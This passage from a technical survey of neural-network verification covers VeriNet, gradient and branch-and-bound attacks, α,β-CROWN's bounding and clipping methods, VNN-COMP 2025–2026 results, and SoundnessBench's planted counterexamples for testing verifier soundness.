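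Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, name two common causes of failure. One is a local minimum of the loss, like the point −0.5 above. The other is a masked gradient, which points the search in an unhelpful direction.

### One round of VeriNet

VeriNet relaxes unstable ReLUs with the same parallel lines as Neurify but stores the result differently. For each neuron it keeps one equation, q, which gives the neuron's value if every earlier unstable neuron lies on its lower line. It also keeps one error for each of those earlier neurons, recording how much the value could change if that neuron lay on its upper line instead:

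```
lower(x) = q(x) + sum of the negative errors
upper(x) = q(x) + sum of the positive errors
```

The errors can cancel, just as terms in the inputs can. In the earlier example with v = ReLU(x) and output 2v − v, Neurify's two equations gave the range [−1, 1.5]. With separate errors, the term 2v has an error of 1 and the term v has an error of ½. Subtracting them leaves ½, and the range shrinks to [−0.5, 1]. The later, released version of Neurify also stores its bounds this way.

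Like Neurify, VeriNet then uses a linear-program solver to look for a candidate counterexample for each wrong label. Once the solver rules out a label for a region, VeriNet ignores that label in all parts of that region.

VeriNet starts a gradient search from each spurious candidate using Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each input coordinate. After every step, it projects the input back into the box and checks whether it is a counterexample. The search ends after a fixed number of steps, or earlier if the loss has almost stopped changing.

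If the search fails, VeriNet splits the neuron with the highest *impact score*, which comes from the stored errors. For a neuron h and n wrong labels still in question, the score is

```
n · (how far h's error lowers the correct label's lower bound)
  + sum over the n labels of (how far h's error raises that label's upper bound)
```

The first term counts n times because a better lower bound for the correct label helps against all n wrong labels. In the poster's network, ReLU(2x − 3y) + ReLU(x + 4y), the first neuron adds an error of 1.2 to the output and the second adds none, so VeriNet would split the first.

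The score omits a split's indirect benefit of tightening the relaxations of neurons in later layers. In *DEEPSPLIT*, Henriksen and Lomuscio included this effect when choosing which neuron to split, and reported speed-ups of around one to two orders of magnitude.

### VeriNet against Neurify

Henriksen and Lomuscio compared the two tools on the three fully connected MNIST networks from the Neurify paper, with a one-hour limit per case. Of the 1,350 cases, 810 were safe and 453 were violated. Both tools timed out on 81, and the comparison omits six on which Neurify did not stop at the time limit.

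VeriNet found each of the 453 counterexamples in less than a second, while Neurify timed out on several. The total speed-up on violated cases was 4,068-fold. That ratio counts every Neurify timeout as 3,600 seconds, so it depends on the time limit and does not describe a typical case.

Because VeriNet had to split a neuron in only one of the 453 cases, Henriksen and Lomuscio credit the gradient search with almost all of the speed-up. This is plausible, but they did not run VeriNet without the search. Some of the solver's first candidates may already have been counterexamples, and plain PGD from random starts might have found many of the remaining counterexamples. On safe cases that required splitting, VeriNet was about ten times as fast as Neurify. An attack cannot help on safe cases, so this gain must come from other parts of the tool, such as the choice of neuron.

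On the convolutional MNIST network, both tools settled all 50 images when each pixel could change by 1 or 2 grey levels. Larger changes gave these results:

| Largest change per pixel | VeriNet: proved / violated / undecided | Neurify: proved / violated / undecided |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 42 / 2 / 6 | 37 / 2 / 11 |
| 10 | 1 / 6 / 43 | 1 / 4 / 45 |
| 15 | 0 / 19 / 31 | 0 / 12 / 38 |

VeriNet's advantage comes entirely from extra proofs at a limit of 5, and entirely from extra counterexamples at 10 and 15. It finds the extra proofs partly because it can split neurons in convolutional layers. At 10 and 15, it left most images undecided even with a gradient search in every round.

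A larger network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, has 56,384 ReLUs. When each pixel could change by up to 0.2 grey levels, VeriNet proved 37 of 50 images robust and found counterexamples for nine. At a limit of 0.5, its bounds proved no images robust, but its attacks found counterexamples for 13, leaving 37 undecided. At a limit of 1, the bounds again proved none, while the attacks found counterexamples for 23.

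### Midpoints, candidates and attacks

The verifiers discussed so far get their test points mainly from three sources:

| Test point | Cost | Works best when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the box | One run of the network | Violations fill much of the box | Violations lie near an edge or corner |
| Solver's candidate | A linear program, which the proof attempt needs anyway, and one run | The relaxation is tight near the violation | The relaxation is loose, so the candidate can lie far from any violation |
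| Gradient attack | A forward and a backward pass for every step | The loss falls steadily towards a violation | The search starts on flat ground or reaches a local minimum |

On the network with five inputs, the solver does better than midpoint tests or gradient search. The output at the midpoint of the box is 0, and testing midpoints alone would find a counterexample only after about 30 cuts towards the corner. A gradient search that starts at the midpoint never moves. The solver maximises the upper line 0.02 · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅), whose only maximum is the corner where every input is 1, so its first candidate is a counterexample.

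The gradient search does better on |x|. The solver may return any input in the first round, such as x = 0.3, and a gradient search from there reaches x = 1 without a split. If the solver returns x = 0, the gradient search fails too, and VeriNet has to split.

When the property is true, an attack only adds to the running time, so tools differ in how often they attack. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) describes a verifier that begins with a gradient search and uses a learned policy to coordinate the search with proof attempts. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) runs PGD in every sub-box. In this method, however, the attack also helps with the proof, because the verifier can discard any sub-box whose guaranteed lower bound is above the smallest value PGD has found elsewhere.

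The verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) runs a 40-step PGD attack before branch and bound. During the search, it tests the inputs at which the relaxed network reaches its lower bound, which takes almost no extra computation. It also repeats a stronger attack with random step sizes and momentum, and stops early if success looks unlikely.

### Violations in the 2025 competition

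In the regular track of *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 1,082 instances, and no other tool found more on any benchmark. NeuralSAT found 1,055, PyRAT 1,018, CORA 946, nnenum 786, NNV 354 and SobolBox 317. But 647 of α,β-CROWN's 1,082 come from one benchmark, safeNLP, which has small text classifiers with 30 inputs. Without safeNLP, α,β-CROWN found 435, NeuralSAT 410, PyRAT 371, CORA 302, NNV 178, nnenum 150 and SobolBox 102. nnenum and SobolBox come last partly because they entered only 11 and nine of the 16 benchmarks, respectively.

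The number of counterexamples that tools missed varied widely between benchmarks. A dash means that the results list no entry for the tool.

| Benchmark | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | CORA | nnenum | NNV | SobolBox |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TLL (lattice networks) | 2 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 47 | 47 | 46 | 46 | 47 | 39 | 43 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 647 | 645 | 647 | 644 | 636 | 176 | 215 |
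| SAT ReLU (encoded logic puzzles) | 2–100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 35 | 16 | 10 |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 784 or 3,072 | 131 | 131 | 128 | 124 | 4 | 57 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 29 | 25 | 25 | 10 | – | 0 | – |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 38 | 37 | 35 | 5 | – | 1 | – |

NNV tests a fixed number of samples before it computes reachable sets, and its results show that this works much better on networks with two inputs than on networks with thousands. SobolBox gave many wrong proofs. It lost credit for 382 of its 795 "holds" answers on safeNLP when the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking counterexamples.

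nnenum's description mentions no gradient attack, yet on ACAS Xu it found all 47 counterexamples, nearly always within a second of starting up. On networks this small, exact enumeration reaches a violation quickly. On the CORA benchmark, it found only 4 of 131. The missing attack is one likely reason, but nnenum also ran without a GPU, and the benchmark deliberately sets short time limits.

Running times on ACAS Xu suggest that an attack usually either succeeds immediately or fails. α,β-CROWN took 6.3 to 6.6 seconds on the violated instances, including 6.0 seconds to start up. NeuralSAT usually finished within a second of starting up, but it took 66 to 114 seconds on five violated instances, where the time limit was 116 seconds.

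The number of violations also depends on how the benchmark designers chose the instances. For a benchmark of vision transformers, they removed every image on which PGD succeeded with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and no tool found a violation in the remaining 200 instances. For ml4acopf, a benchmark on power grids, the designers adjusted the properties until a simple PGD attack failed on all of them, but α,β-CROWN still found five violations. The SoundnessBench benchmark uses networks trained so that such attacks miss their counterexamples.

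### Searching neuron states for counterexamples

Zhang and colleagues' BaB-Attack uses branch and bound mainly to find violations. It searches over neuron states, so it can leave a local minimum that would trap PGD. For example, on |x| with X = [−0.5, 1], PGD can get stuck at −0.5. Splitting on the first neuron shows that the output is at most 0.5 for x ≤ 0, so any violation of the 0.9 limit must have x > 0.

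A verifier that always splits the region with the worst bound tends to build a wide, shallow search tree. An attack needs to go deep in the tree quickly, because a region's bounds become exact only when every neuron's state is fixed. BaB-Attack therefore splits several neurons at once, computes bounds for all resulting regions on a GPU, and keeps a random selection. A region with lower bound b on the loss is weighted by exp(−0.1 · b) if b is negative, and by zero otherwise, so a region with b = −20 has about 2.7 times the weight of one with b = −10. A mixed-integer solver then searches the most promising regions, where many neuron states are already fixed.

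Ordinary attacks supply a pool of near misses, inputs that come close to breaking the property. If a neuron has the same state for nearly all of them, BaB-Attack can fix that state to shrink the solver's problem. It also takes a single near miss, frees only the neurons whose states vary across the pool, and uses the solver to search for a better input nearby.

Zhang and colleagues first ran two kinds of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, and AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. They kept the images on which all of these attacks failed and α,β-CROWN could not prove robustness. They then compared BaB-Attack with a mixed-integer solver working on the whole problem, with an hour for each image:

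| Network | Found by ordinary attacks | Still undecided | Found by the solver (average time) | Found by BaB-Attack (average time) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST A | 1,576 | 47 | 20 (66 s) | 20 (36 s) |
| MNIST B | 2,271 | 616 | 20 (2,210 s) | 32 (167 s) |
| CIFAR C | 1,664 | 151 | 3 (989 s) | 3 (55 s) |
| CIFAR D | 1,643 | 265 | 1 (867 s) | 1 (96 s) |
| CIFAR E | 2,069 | 914 | 3 (1,852 s) | 6 (108 s) |
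| CIFAR F | 4,207 | 1,207 | 9 (938 s) | 26 (66 s) |

On these six networks, ordinary attacks found 13,430 violations and BaB-Attack added 88, less than 1% of the combined total. BaB-Attack left 3,112 images undecided, and nobody knows how many of them have counterexamples. The near misses were also important on MNIST B, where the search from the top of the tree found six violations on its own and 31 when combined with the search around near misses.

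BaB-Attack often takes minutes where a gradient attack takes seconds, so Zhang and colleagues recommend it only for cases that faster attacks leave unresolved. α,β-CROWN now includes it, according to Zhang's conference slides on *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*.

More recent work changes the order in which a verifier examines regions. This matters mainly when a property is false, because the search can stop at the first counterexample. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) ranks regions by how likely they are to contain a counterexample and explores them with Monte-Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that favours promising branches but still tries neglected ones. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) also focuses on search order.

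Attacks on neural networks can also help find faults in other kinds of systems. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) trains a network to imitate a physical system from recorded data, then searches the network for violations of a requirement on the system's reachable states. A tool called DNNF translates this requirement into a set of robustness properties, so that PGD and similar attacks apply. The framework can also call Reluplex, Neurify or nnenum. A counterexample for the network is only a candidate for the real system, because the two may behave differently at that input.

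## α,β-CROWN: attack first, then split in large batches on a GPU

α,β-CROWN combines a gradient attack with branch and bound, and uses a GPU to bound many sub-problems at the same time. Its developers included Shiqi Wang, the first author of the ReluVal and Neurify papers. The tool had the highest score at VNN-COMP 2021. In the regular track of the 2025 competition, it produced more counterexamples and more proofs in total than any other tool.

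The name α,β-CROWN refers to three bounding methods. CROWN (2018) generalises Fast-Lin's pair of lines, α-CROWN (2021) adjusts the lines to suit the property, and β-CROWN (2021) adds neuron splits.

### Letting the lower line turn

Fast-Lin and Neurify enclose an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. CROWN keeps the upper line but lets the lower one turn about the origin. If the neuron's value z before the ReLU lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, then

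```
α·z  ≤  ReLU(z)  ≤  u/(u − l) · (z − l),     for any α from 0 to 1
```

Zhou and colleagues give a short proof of the left-hand side. α·z is at most 0 when z is negative and at most z when z is positive, and these are the ReLU's outputs in the two cases. Fast-Lin's lower line is the case α = u/(u − l). CROWN usually sets α to 1 if u is larger than |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the upper and lower lines.

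These tools rewrite a property as g(x) ≥ 0 and look for a lower bound on g. For example, "the output is at most 1.1" becomes 1.1 − f(x) ≥ 0. CROWN starts from the weights of the last layer and works back to the inputs. Suppose g depends on ReLU(z) with coefficient A at some point in this process. CROWN replaces that term with a linear one in z:

| State of the neuron | New coefficient of z | Added to the constant |
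|---|---|---|
| Active | A | 0 |
| Inactive | 0 | 0 |
| Unstable, A ≥ 0 | A·α | 0 |
| Unstable, A < 0 | A·u/(u − l) | −A·u·l/(u − l) |

A positive coefficient needs the lower line and a negative one needs the upper line. At the inputs, the result is a linear function a·x + c that never exceeds g. If the box has centre x̂ and half-widths ε, the smallest value of this function is

```
a·x̂ − Σ |aₖ|·εₖ + c
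```

CROWN works backwards, so terms can cancel before it relaxes anything. In the earlier example with v = ReLU(x), x in [−1, 1] and output 2v − v, the coefficients of v add up to 1 before CROWN reaches the ReLU. The upper line then gives a maximum of 1 and the lower line with α = 0 gives a minimum of 0, so the range is exact. Neurify gave [−1, 1.5] and VeriNet gave [−0.5, 1].

No fixed rule for α is best for every network. Consider

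```
g(x) = ReLU(x) − ½·ReLU(x + 1) + ½,   X = [−1, 3]
```

The second neuron is always active, so g(x) = ReLU(x) − x/2, which equals |x|/2 and is never negative. After relaxing the first neuron, CROWN has the lower bound (α − ½)·x, and its minimum over the box depends on α:

| α | Source of this value | Lower bound on g |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0 | ReluVal's constant | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | Best choice | 0 |
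| 0.75 | Fast-Lin's slope | −0.25 |
| 1 | CROWN's usual rule | −0.5 |

Only α = 0.5 proves the property. CROWN's rule does worse than Fast-Lin's here because it treats each neuron in isolation and doesn't account for the term −x/2.

α-CROWN finds such values by gradient ascent. It treats the final bound as a function of all the α values and repeatedly moves them in the direction that raises it. In the example, the bound for α above 0.5 is 0.5 − α, so a search that starts at 1 moves down towards 0.5. Each neuron can have a different α for each quantity that the tool bounds. α,β-CROWN also optimises the bounds on hidden neurons, since narrower ranges there improve the upper lines in later steps.

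### Neuron splits without a linear program

After splitting on a neuron, Neurify needs a linear-program solver because the region is no longer a box. β-CROWN keeps the box and moves the new constraint into the bound. For any multiplier β ≥ 0,

```
in the branch z ≥ 0:   g(x) ≥ g(x) − β·z(x)
in the branch z ≤ 0:   g(x) ≥ g(x) + β·z(x)
```

In both cases the added term is zero or negative throughout the branch, so a lower bound for the right-hand side over the whole box is also a lower bound for g in the branch. The only change to the backward pass is subtracting β from the coefficient of z, or adding it.

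The network from Wang and colleagues' poster shows the effect. Its output is ReLU(2x − 3y) + ReLU(x + 4y), with x and y in [0, 1]. In the branch where the first neuron is active, the output is 3x + y and 2x − 3y is at least 0. Suppose the limit in this branch is 3.7. For any β ≥ 0,

```
output  ≤  3x + y + β·(2x − 3y)
```

The bound is valid for β = 0, ⅓ and 1, but of these only β = ⅓ makes it tight enough to prove the property. With β = 0, the right-hand side can reach 4. With β = ⅓, the terms in y cancel and leave 3⅔·x, which is at most 3⅔, the exact maximum in the branch. With β = 1, the right-hand side is 5x − 2y, which can reach 5.

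β-CROWN optimises the α and β values together:

```
lower bound on g in the branch
   =  max over 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 and β ≥ 0 of  [ min over the box of  a(α, β)·x + c(α, β) ]
```

The bound is sound even if the search stops before reaching the maximum, because any α between 0 and 1 gives a line below the ReLU, and any β of at least 0 adds a term that cannot raise g within the branch. If a gradient step takes a value out of its range, the program moves it to the nearest allowed value. A loose bound may force another split, but it cannot produce a false proof, apart from rounding errors.

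The best multipliers give the same bound as a linear program built from the same linear bounds and split constraints. Gradient ascent usually gets close to that bound without reaching it. α,β-CROWN still needs a licence for the commercial solver Gurobi on some benchmarks because it uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks.

### From one attack to thousands of sub-problems

α,β-CROWN normally begins with projected gradient descent, since one counterexample ends the run. If the attack fails, the tool bounds g over the whole region, using optimised slopes where necessary. According to Ladner and colleagues, SuperSimple uses the same library for bound propagation. It stops at this point, whereas α,β-CROWN starts branch and bound.

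The search takes a batch of waiting sub-problems, bounds them all in one pass, and discards those with a positive lower bound. It splits the others and adds their halves to the waiting list. The sub-problems in a batch share the network's weights and differ only in their boxes, slopes and multipliers, so a GPU can stack their matrices and do the same multiplications for thousands of them at once. A linear-program solver is harder to run this way because its sequence of steps varies from problem to problem.

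On lsnc, a benchmark of small control networks, Zhou and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN without their new method worked through a total of 142,293,985 sub-problems in 115.27 seconds, or about 1.2 million per second. These networks have only about 275 parameters each. On ACAS Xu, with 13,000 parameters per network, the rate was about 26,000 per second.

One disadvantage of large batches is that the tool must choose thousands of regions before it computes bounds for any of them, whereas a search that handles one region at a time can use the result of each split to choose the next region. The GPU may also be mostly idle in the first and last rounds, when there are few regions to process.

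### Splitting inputs or neurons

α,β-CROWN can split either inputs or neurons, and the number of inputs largely determines which works better. Cutting an input narrows the box, so a new pass through the network can tighten the bounds at every layer. Splitting a neuron leaves the box unchanged. A full new pass would still tighten other neurons' bounds, but it costs too much in a large network, which has far more hidden neurons than outputs. Implementations therefore usually keep the hidden bounds from the start of the search and improve only the final one.

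Zhou and colleagues name ACAS Xu, lsnc and nn4sys as the hardest competition benchmarks on which α,β-CROWN splits inputs. nn4sys contains networks for computer systems, such as ones that predict where a record lies in a database. The tool splits neurons on image classifiers with thousands of inputs, including those in the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks.

Several other benchmarks in the 2026 competition also have few inputs and are natural candidates for input splitting:

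| Benchmark | Task | Inputs | Parameters | Instances |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TLL | Lattice networks | 2 | 17,000–67 million | 32 |
| cersyve | Safety certificates for controllers | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 |
| LinearizeNN | Aircraft taxiing | 4 | 203,000 | 60 |
| ACAS Xu | Collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 186 |
| cGAN | Generated camera images | 5 | 500,000–68 million | 21 |
| lsnc | Stability of a quadrotor controller | 6 | 275 | 80 |
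| nn4sys | Databases and video streaming | 1–308 | 33,000–37 million | 194 |

Together they account for 585 of the regular track's 3,373 instances, or about 17%. The cGAN networks are large but have only five inputs. One part generates an image from these five numbers, and another estimates the distance to a vehicle in that image. A verifier can split the five input intervals instead of individual pixels, although each bound takes more computation than on ACAS Xu.

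The tool's released code usually scores each input by multiplying the width of its interval by the absolute value of its coefficient in the linear bound on g, then halves the interval with the highest score. This takes almost no extra computation because the coefficients are already available. The rule resembles ReluVal's smear score and, like it, can choose an input that strongly affects the output but causes none of the error.

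A common score for neurons is based on the constant in the upper line multiplied by the neuron's coefficient in the backward pass. It estimates how much relaxing that neuron loosens the final bound. On the poster's network, the score is 1.2 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, the same values as VeriNet's impact score.

Other tools make similar choices. PyRAT, developed at the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ones. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits both at the same time.

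### Clip-and-Verify: using a bound twice

When a bound fails to prove the property on a whole box, its linear equation still shows which inputs could violate the property. Clip-and-Verify uses such equations to shrink the box (*relaxed clipping*) and to tighten the bounds on individual neurons (*complete clipping*).

In the steering example with a limit of 14, x lies in [4, 6], y lies in [1, 5], and any violation must satisfy x + 2y ≥ 14. Relaxed clipping therefore shrinks the interval for y to [4, 5]. For a general constraint a·x + c ≤ 0, it gives every input except xᵢ its most favourable value, which leads to the formula

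```
limit for xᵢ = ( −c − Σ over k ≠ i of (aₖ·x̂ₖ − |aₖ|·εₖ) ) / aᵢ
```

This is a new upper limit if aᵢ is positive and a new lower limit if aᵢ is negative. The result is the smallest box containing every input from the old box that satisfies the constraint.

Clipping after a cut can remove more of the box than clipping before it. If the verifier clips first, the remaining box is [4, 6] × [4, 5], with an area of 2, and cutting it in half removes nothing. If the verifier first cuts x at 5 and then clips both halves, it keeps y ≥ 4.5 in the left half and y ≥ 4 in the right half, for a total area of 1.5. Zhou and colleagues therefore pass the parent's equation to both halves and clip each one after the split.

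Complete clipping keeps the constraint itself, which excludes more inputs than the smaller box does. Suppose a hidden neuron has the value z = x + y − 8.5 before the ReLU. On the original box z ranges from −3.5 to 2.5, and after relaxed clipping from −0.5 to 2.5, so the neuron is still unstable. Complete clipping adds the constraint with a multiplier, much as β-CROWN does with a split:

```
z  ≥  x + y − 8.5 + β·(14 − x − 2y),     for any β ≥ 0
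```

The minimum of the right-hand side over the original box is −3.5 at β = 0. It rises to 0.5 at β = ½, stays there until β = 1, and then falls. The neuron is therefore active wherever a violation is possible, so it no longer needs a relaxation.

The algorithm can find the best β without gradient ascent. The bound is a concave, piecewise-linear function of β, and its slope changes only where the coefficient of an input changes sign, which happens at ½ and 1 in the example. The algorithm sorts these points and finds the one where the bound stops rising, which takes O(n log n) time for n inputs. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time, so the bound may not be the best possible, but it is always valid.

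In one test, a round of this procedure took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when limited to ten iterations, and the average errors were similar. Shrinking the box takes even less computation. For a network with three hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, a full new pass could take 10 seconds per sub-problem, while evaluating the stored equations on the smaller box took 0.3 seconds.

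Neuron splits also supply constraints. In a branch that requires z ≥ 0, the upper equation of z must be at least 0 for every input, because z never exceeds it. Using the lower equation instead could remove valid inputs, an error similar to the one Henriksen corrected in Neurify's program. For large networks, the tool applies complete clipping only to the neurons with the highest scores and relies on the smaller box to tighten the bounds on the others.

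### Controllers with a proof of stability

The largest reduction in sub-problems came on lsnc, which concerns controllers meant to return a system to a target state. The standard proof that they do uses a *Lyapunov function* V, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step, the system keeps moving towards the target.

This needs to hold only in a region around the target, such as all states with V(x) < c. The verifier has to show that, for every such state other than the target,

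```
V(next state) < V(x)     and     the next state stays inside the input box
```

A system that starts in the region then remains there, since V can only fall further below c. Combining the controller, the model of the system and V into a single network turns this into an ordinary verification problem. The region is not a box, so for each box the verifier has to show either that the conditions hold or that V(x) is at least c, which means the box lies outside the region.

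The controller in the earlier feedback example halves the state at each step, so V(x) = |x| decreases by |x|/2, which is positive everywhere except at the target. Near x = 0 the decrease is arbitrarily small, so even a slight overestimate prevents a proof. The lsnc instances avoid the target by using rings of the form c₁ < V(x) < c₂. In the example, the decrease is more than 0.05 throughout the ring 0.1 < |x| < 1. A proof for a ring shows that the system moves inwards until it reaches the inner set, but does not cover what happens there.

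lsnc models a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with six numbers as its state. A small ReLU network approximates the physical equations. A proof therefore applies to the approximate model, and carrying it over to the real aircraft would require a separate bound on the approximation error.

Zhou and colleagues counted sub-problems and measured the total time for proved instances on three benchmarks:

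| Benchmark | Method | Sub-problems | Time (s) | Proved |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| lsnc | No clipping | 142,293,985 | 115.27 | 40 |
| lsnc | Relaxed | 92,402,227 | 99.12 | 40 |
| lsnc | Relaxed, after splitting | 66,412,652 | 98.42 | 40 |
| lsnc | Complete | 5,334,421 | 84.30 | 40 |
| ACAS Xu | No clipping | 7,154,387 | 280.51 | 138 |
| ACAS Xu | Relaxed | 3,124,100 | 151.37 | 139 |
| ACAS Xu | Relaxed, after splitting | 2,557,715 | 150.25 | 139 |
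| ACAS Xu | Complete | 1,533,068 | 168.57 | 139 |
| nn4sys | No clipping | 4,440,252 | 1,580.66 | 194 |
| nn4sys | Relaxed | 2,691,750 | 1,193.89 | 194 |
| nn4sys | Relaxed, after splitting | 2,300,894 | 1,166.08 | 194 |
| nn4sys | Complete | 2,141,288 | 2,846.06 | 194 |

On lsnc, complete clipping reduced the number of sub-problems by 96% but the time by only 27%, because the average time per sub-problem rose from 0.8 to 16 microseconds. Part of this increase is the time spent on clipping itself, which has to improve the bounds of many neurons in every sub-problem. Another part probably arises because the GPU takes almost as long to process a small batch as a large one, and the rounds of the search still have to run one after another. Fixed overhead also matters more when the average instance takes only two or three seconds.

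The paper's notation suggests that the times without clipping come from the 2024 competition, so the hardware may have differed. Comparing the clipping methods with each other avoids this problem and shows the same pattern. On lsnc, going from relaxed clipping after splitting to complete clipping cut the number of remaining sub-problems by 92% but the running time by only 14%.

Complete clipping is not always worthwhile. On nn4sys, it removed few sub-problems beyond those relaxed clipping had already removed, and the run took 80% longer than with no clipping. On ACAS Xu, relaxed clipping was slightly faster. With the additional instance that clipping proved there, all 186 ACAS Xu instances are resolved, of which 139 hold and 47 are violated.

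The benefit was much larger on three harder control problems, where the tool had to cover large regions of states. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN did not finish any of them within three days. On a quadrotor, relaxed clipping needed 58 hours and 2.6 billion sub-problems, while complete clipping needed 22 hours and 1.1 billion. On a version with a larger region, only complete clipping succeeded, after 29 hours and about 1.5 billion sub-problems. On the first quadrotor problem, switching from relaxed to complete clipping reduced the time slightly more than the number of sub-problems, so the extra work per sub-problem was not a disadvantage in a search of this size.

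On image networks, where the tool splits neurons, adding clipping to β-CROWN proved two to seven more instances per benchmark. BICCOS is another addition to α,β-CROWN. When the search rules out a combination of neuron states, BICCOS turns that result into a linear constraint for other branches. The table below gives the number of instances proved, and its last column gives an upper bound on the number any verifier could prove.

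| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With clipping | With BICCOS | With both | Upper limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| oval22 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

Even with both additions, the tool left up to 37 of the 168 CIFAR-100 instances unproved.

### The tools in 2025 and 2026

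VNN-COMP runs all tools on Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. Each team chooses between a machine with more processor cores and one with a GPU. Each benchmark's designers set a time limit for each instance, and faster answers earn no extra points. For each benchmark, the organisers scale the scores so that the best tool receives 100, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. Benchmarks enter the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for them, and the rest go into an extended track.

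Eight teams entered in 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. There were 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. The 2026 results, which the organisers presented in Lisbon on 24 July, cover 13 tools, with 24 regular and six extended benchmarks. The scores below are for the 2025 regular track, where the highest possible total was 1,600:

| Tool | Place in 2025 | Score in 2025 | Instances solved in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
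|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | – | 2 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 4 |
| NNV | 5 | 796.4 | 1,101 | 5 |
| CORA | 4 | 987.2 | 1,872 | 6 |
| Bright | – | – | – | 7 |
| n2v | – | – | – | 8 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | – | 9 |
| ACT | – | – | – | 10 |
| nnenum | 6 | 740.3 | 1,596 | 11 |
| SobolBox | 7 | 593.3 | 1,439 | 12 |
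| Agate | – | – | – | 13 |

The 2025 scores use the stricter of two rules for accepting counterexamples. Under the other, which allows a small numerical tolerance, α,β-CROWN scored exactly 1,600, so it was the best or joint best on all 16 benchmarks. nnenum solved far more instances than NNV but ranked below it because it entered 11 benchmarks and NNV entered 15. The totals also depend on how much each team tunes its tool, since settings may differ between benchmarks. NeuralSAT's developers say it needs no such tuning. It combines bound propagation with conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from logic solvers that records why a combination of choices failed.

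*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* concludes that the best tools are converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound on GPUs. Vibecheck, a new tool that came second in 2026, fits this trend. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, the developer of nnenum, built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck combines star sets and zonotopes with optimised slopes, a mixed-integer solver and a GPU search. nnenum also took part, running without a GPU, and came eleventh.

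A tool's rank also depends on how well it is programmed. Agate uses interval arithmetic and input splitting on a GPU, and it came last partly because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid. α,β-CROWN is also available outside research. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, an example for the 2026 release of MATLAB, uses the tool to verify the collision-avoidance networks through an add-on for the company's deep-learning software.

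## Hidden counterexamples and rounding errors: when the answer is wrong

Anyone can expose a wrong "violated" by running the network on the reported input, but a wrong "holds" comes with no input to test. A "holds" answer depends on the rule the verifier applies to each type of layer, on its arithmetic, and on its record of the regions still to examine. On one instance of the first ACAS Xu property, ReluVal's proof covers 621,592 boxes, and an error in any one of them could hide a counterexample.

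Developers have mostly discovered such errors when another tool found a counterexample. This check fails on the hardest instances, where no other tool finds an answer. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 competition in which Marabou reported "holds" on every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark, and no entrant could find a counterexample to any of them. The organisers later traced the results to problems with an external solver and judged them unsound.

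### Planting counterexamples

To test verifiers without relying on other verifiers, Zhou and colleagues (not the Zhou of *Clip-and-Verify*) trained networks whose counterexamples they knew in advance. Each network sorts random points into two classes, and the property to verify is that no small change to a point alters its class. For ten points per network, they picked a random input near a corner of the box of allowed inputs around the point and trained the network to misclassify it. They planted no counterexample for ten other points, so that a tool's developers could not assume every property was false.

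The training minimises the sum of two terms:

```
planted term = average of max(0, right label's score − wrong label's score + 0.01)
attack term  = average classification loss on inputs that a gradient attack has found
```

The first term makes the planted input a counterexample, and the second removes counterexamples that an attack can find. These aims conflict because the planted input lies in the same box that the network must otherwise classify correctly. The margin of 0.01 helps because the first term has no further effect once the wrong label leads by that amount, and a larger lead would make the counterexample easier for attacks to find.

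The second term uses the attack's results from the last 300 passes through the data, because training only on the newest results tended to undo earlier progress. In four test settings, networks trained with the margin hid an average of 5.8 to 10 out of ten counterexamples, while those trained without it hid at most 1.2. Networks trained only on the newest attack results hid none.

Zhou and colleagues then attacked the finished networks with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack. The attacks failed to find 206 of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks. On one network with 25 input values, the counterexamples lay on average 0.00026 from the nearest correctly classified point, while each value could change by 0.5. A cube that extends 0.00026 in each direction fills about 10⁻⁸² of the allowed input region, so random sampling has almost no chance of hitting it.

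### What the benchmark caught

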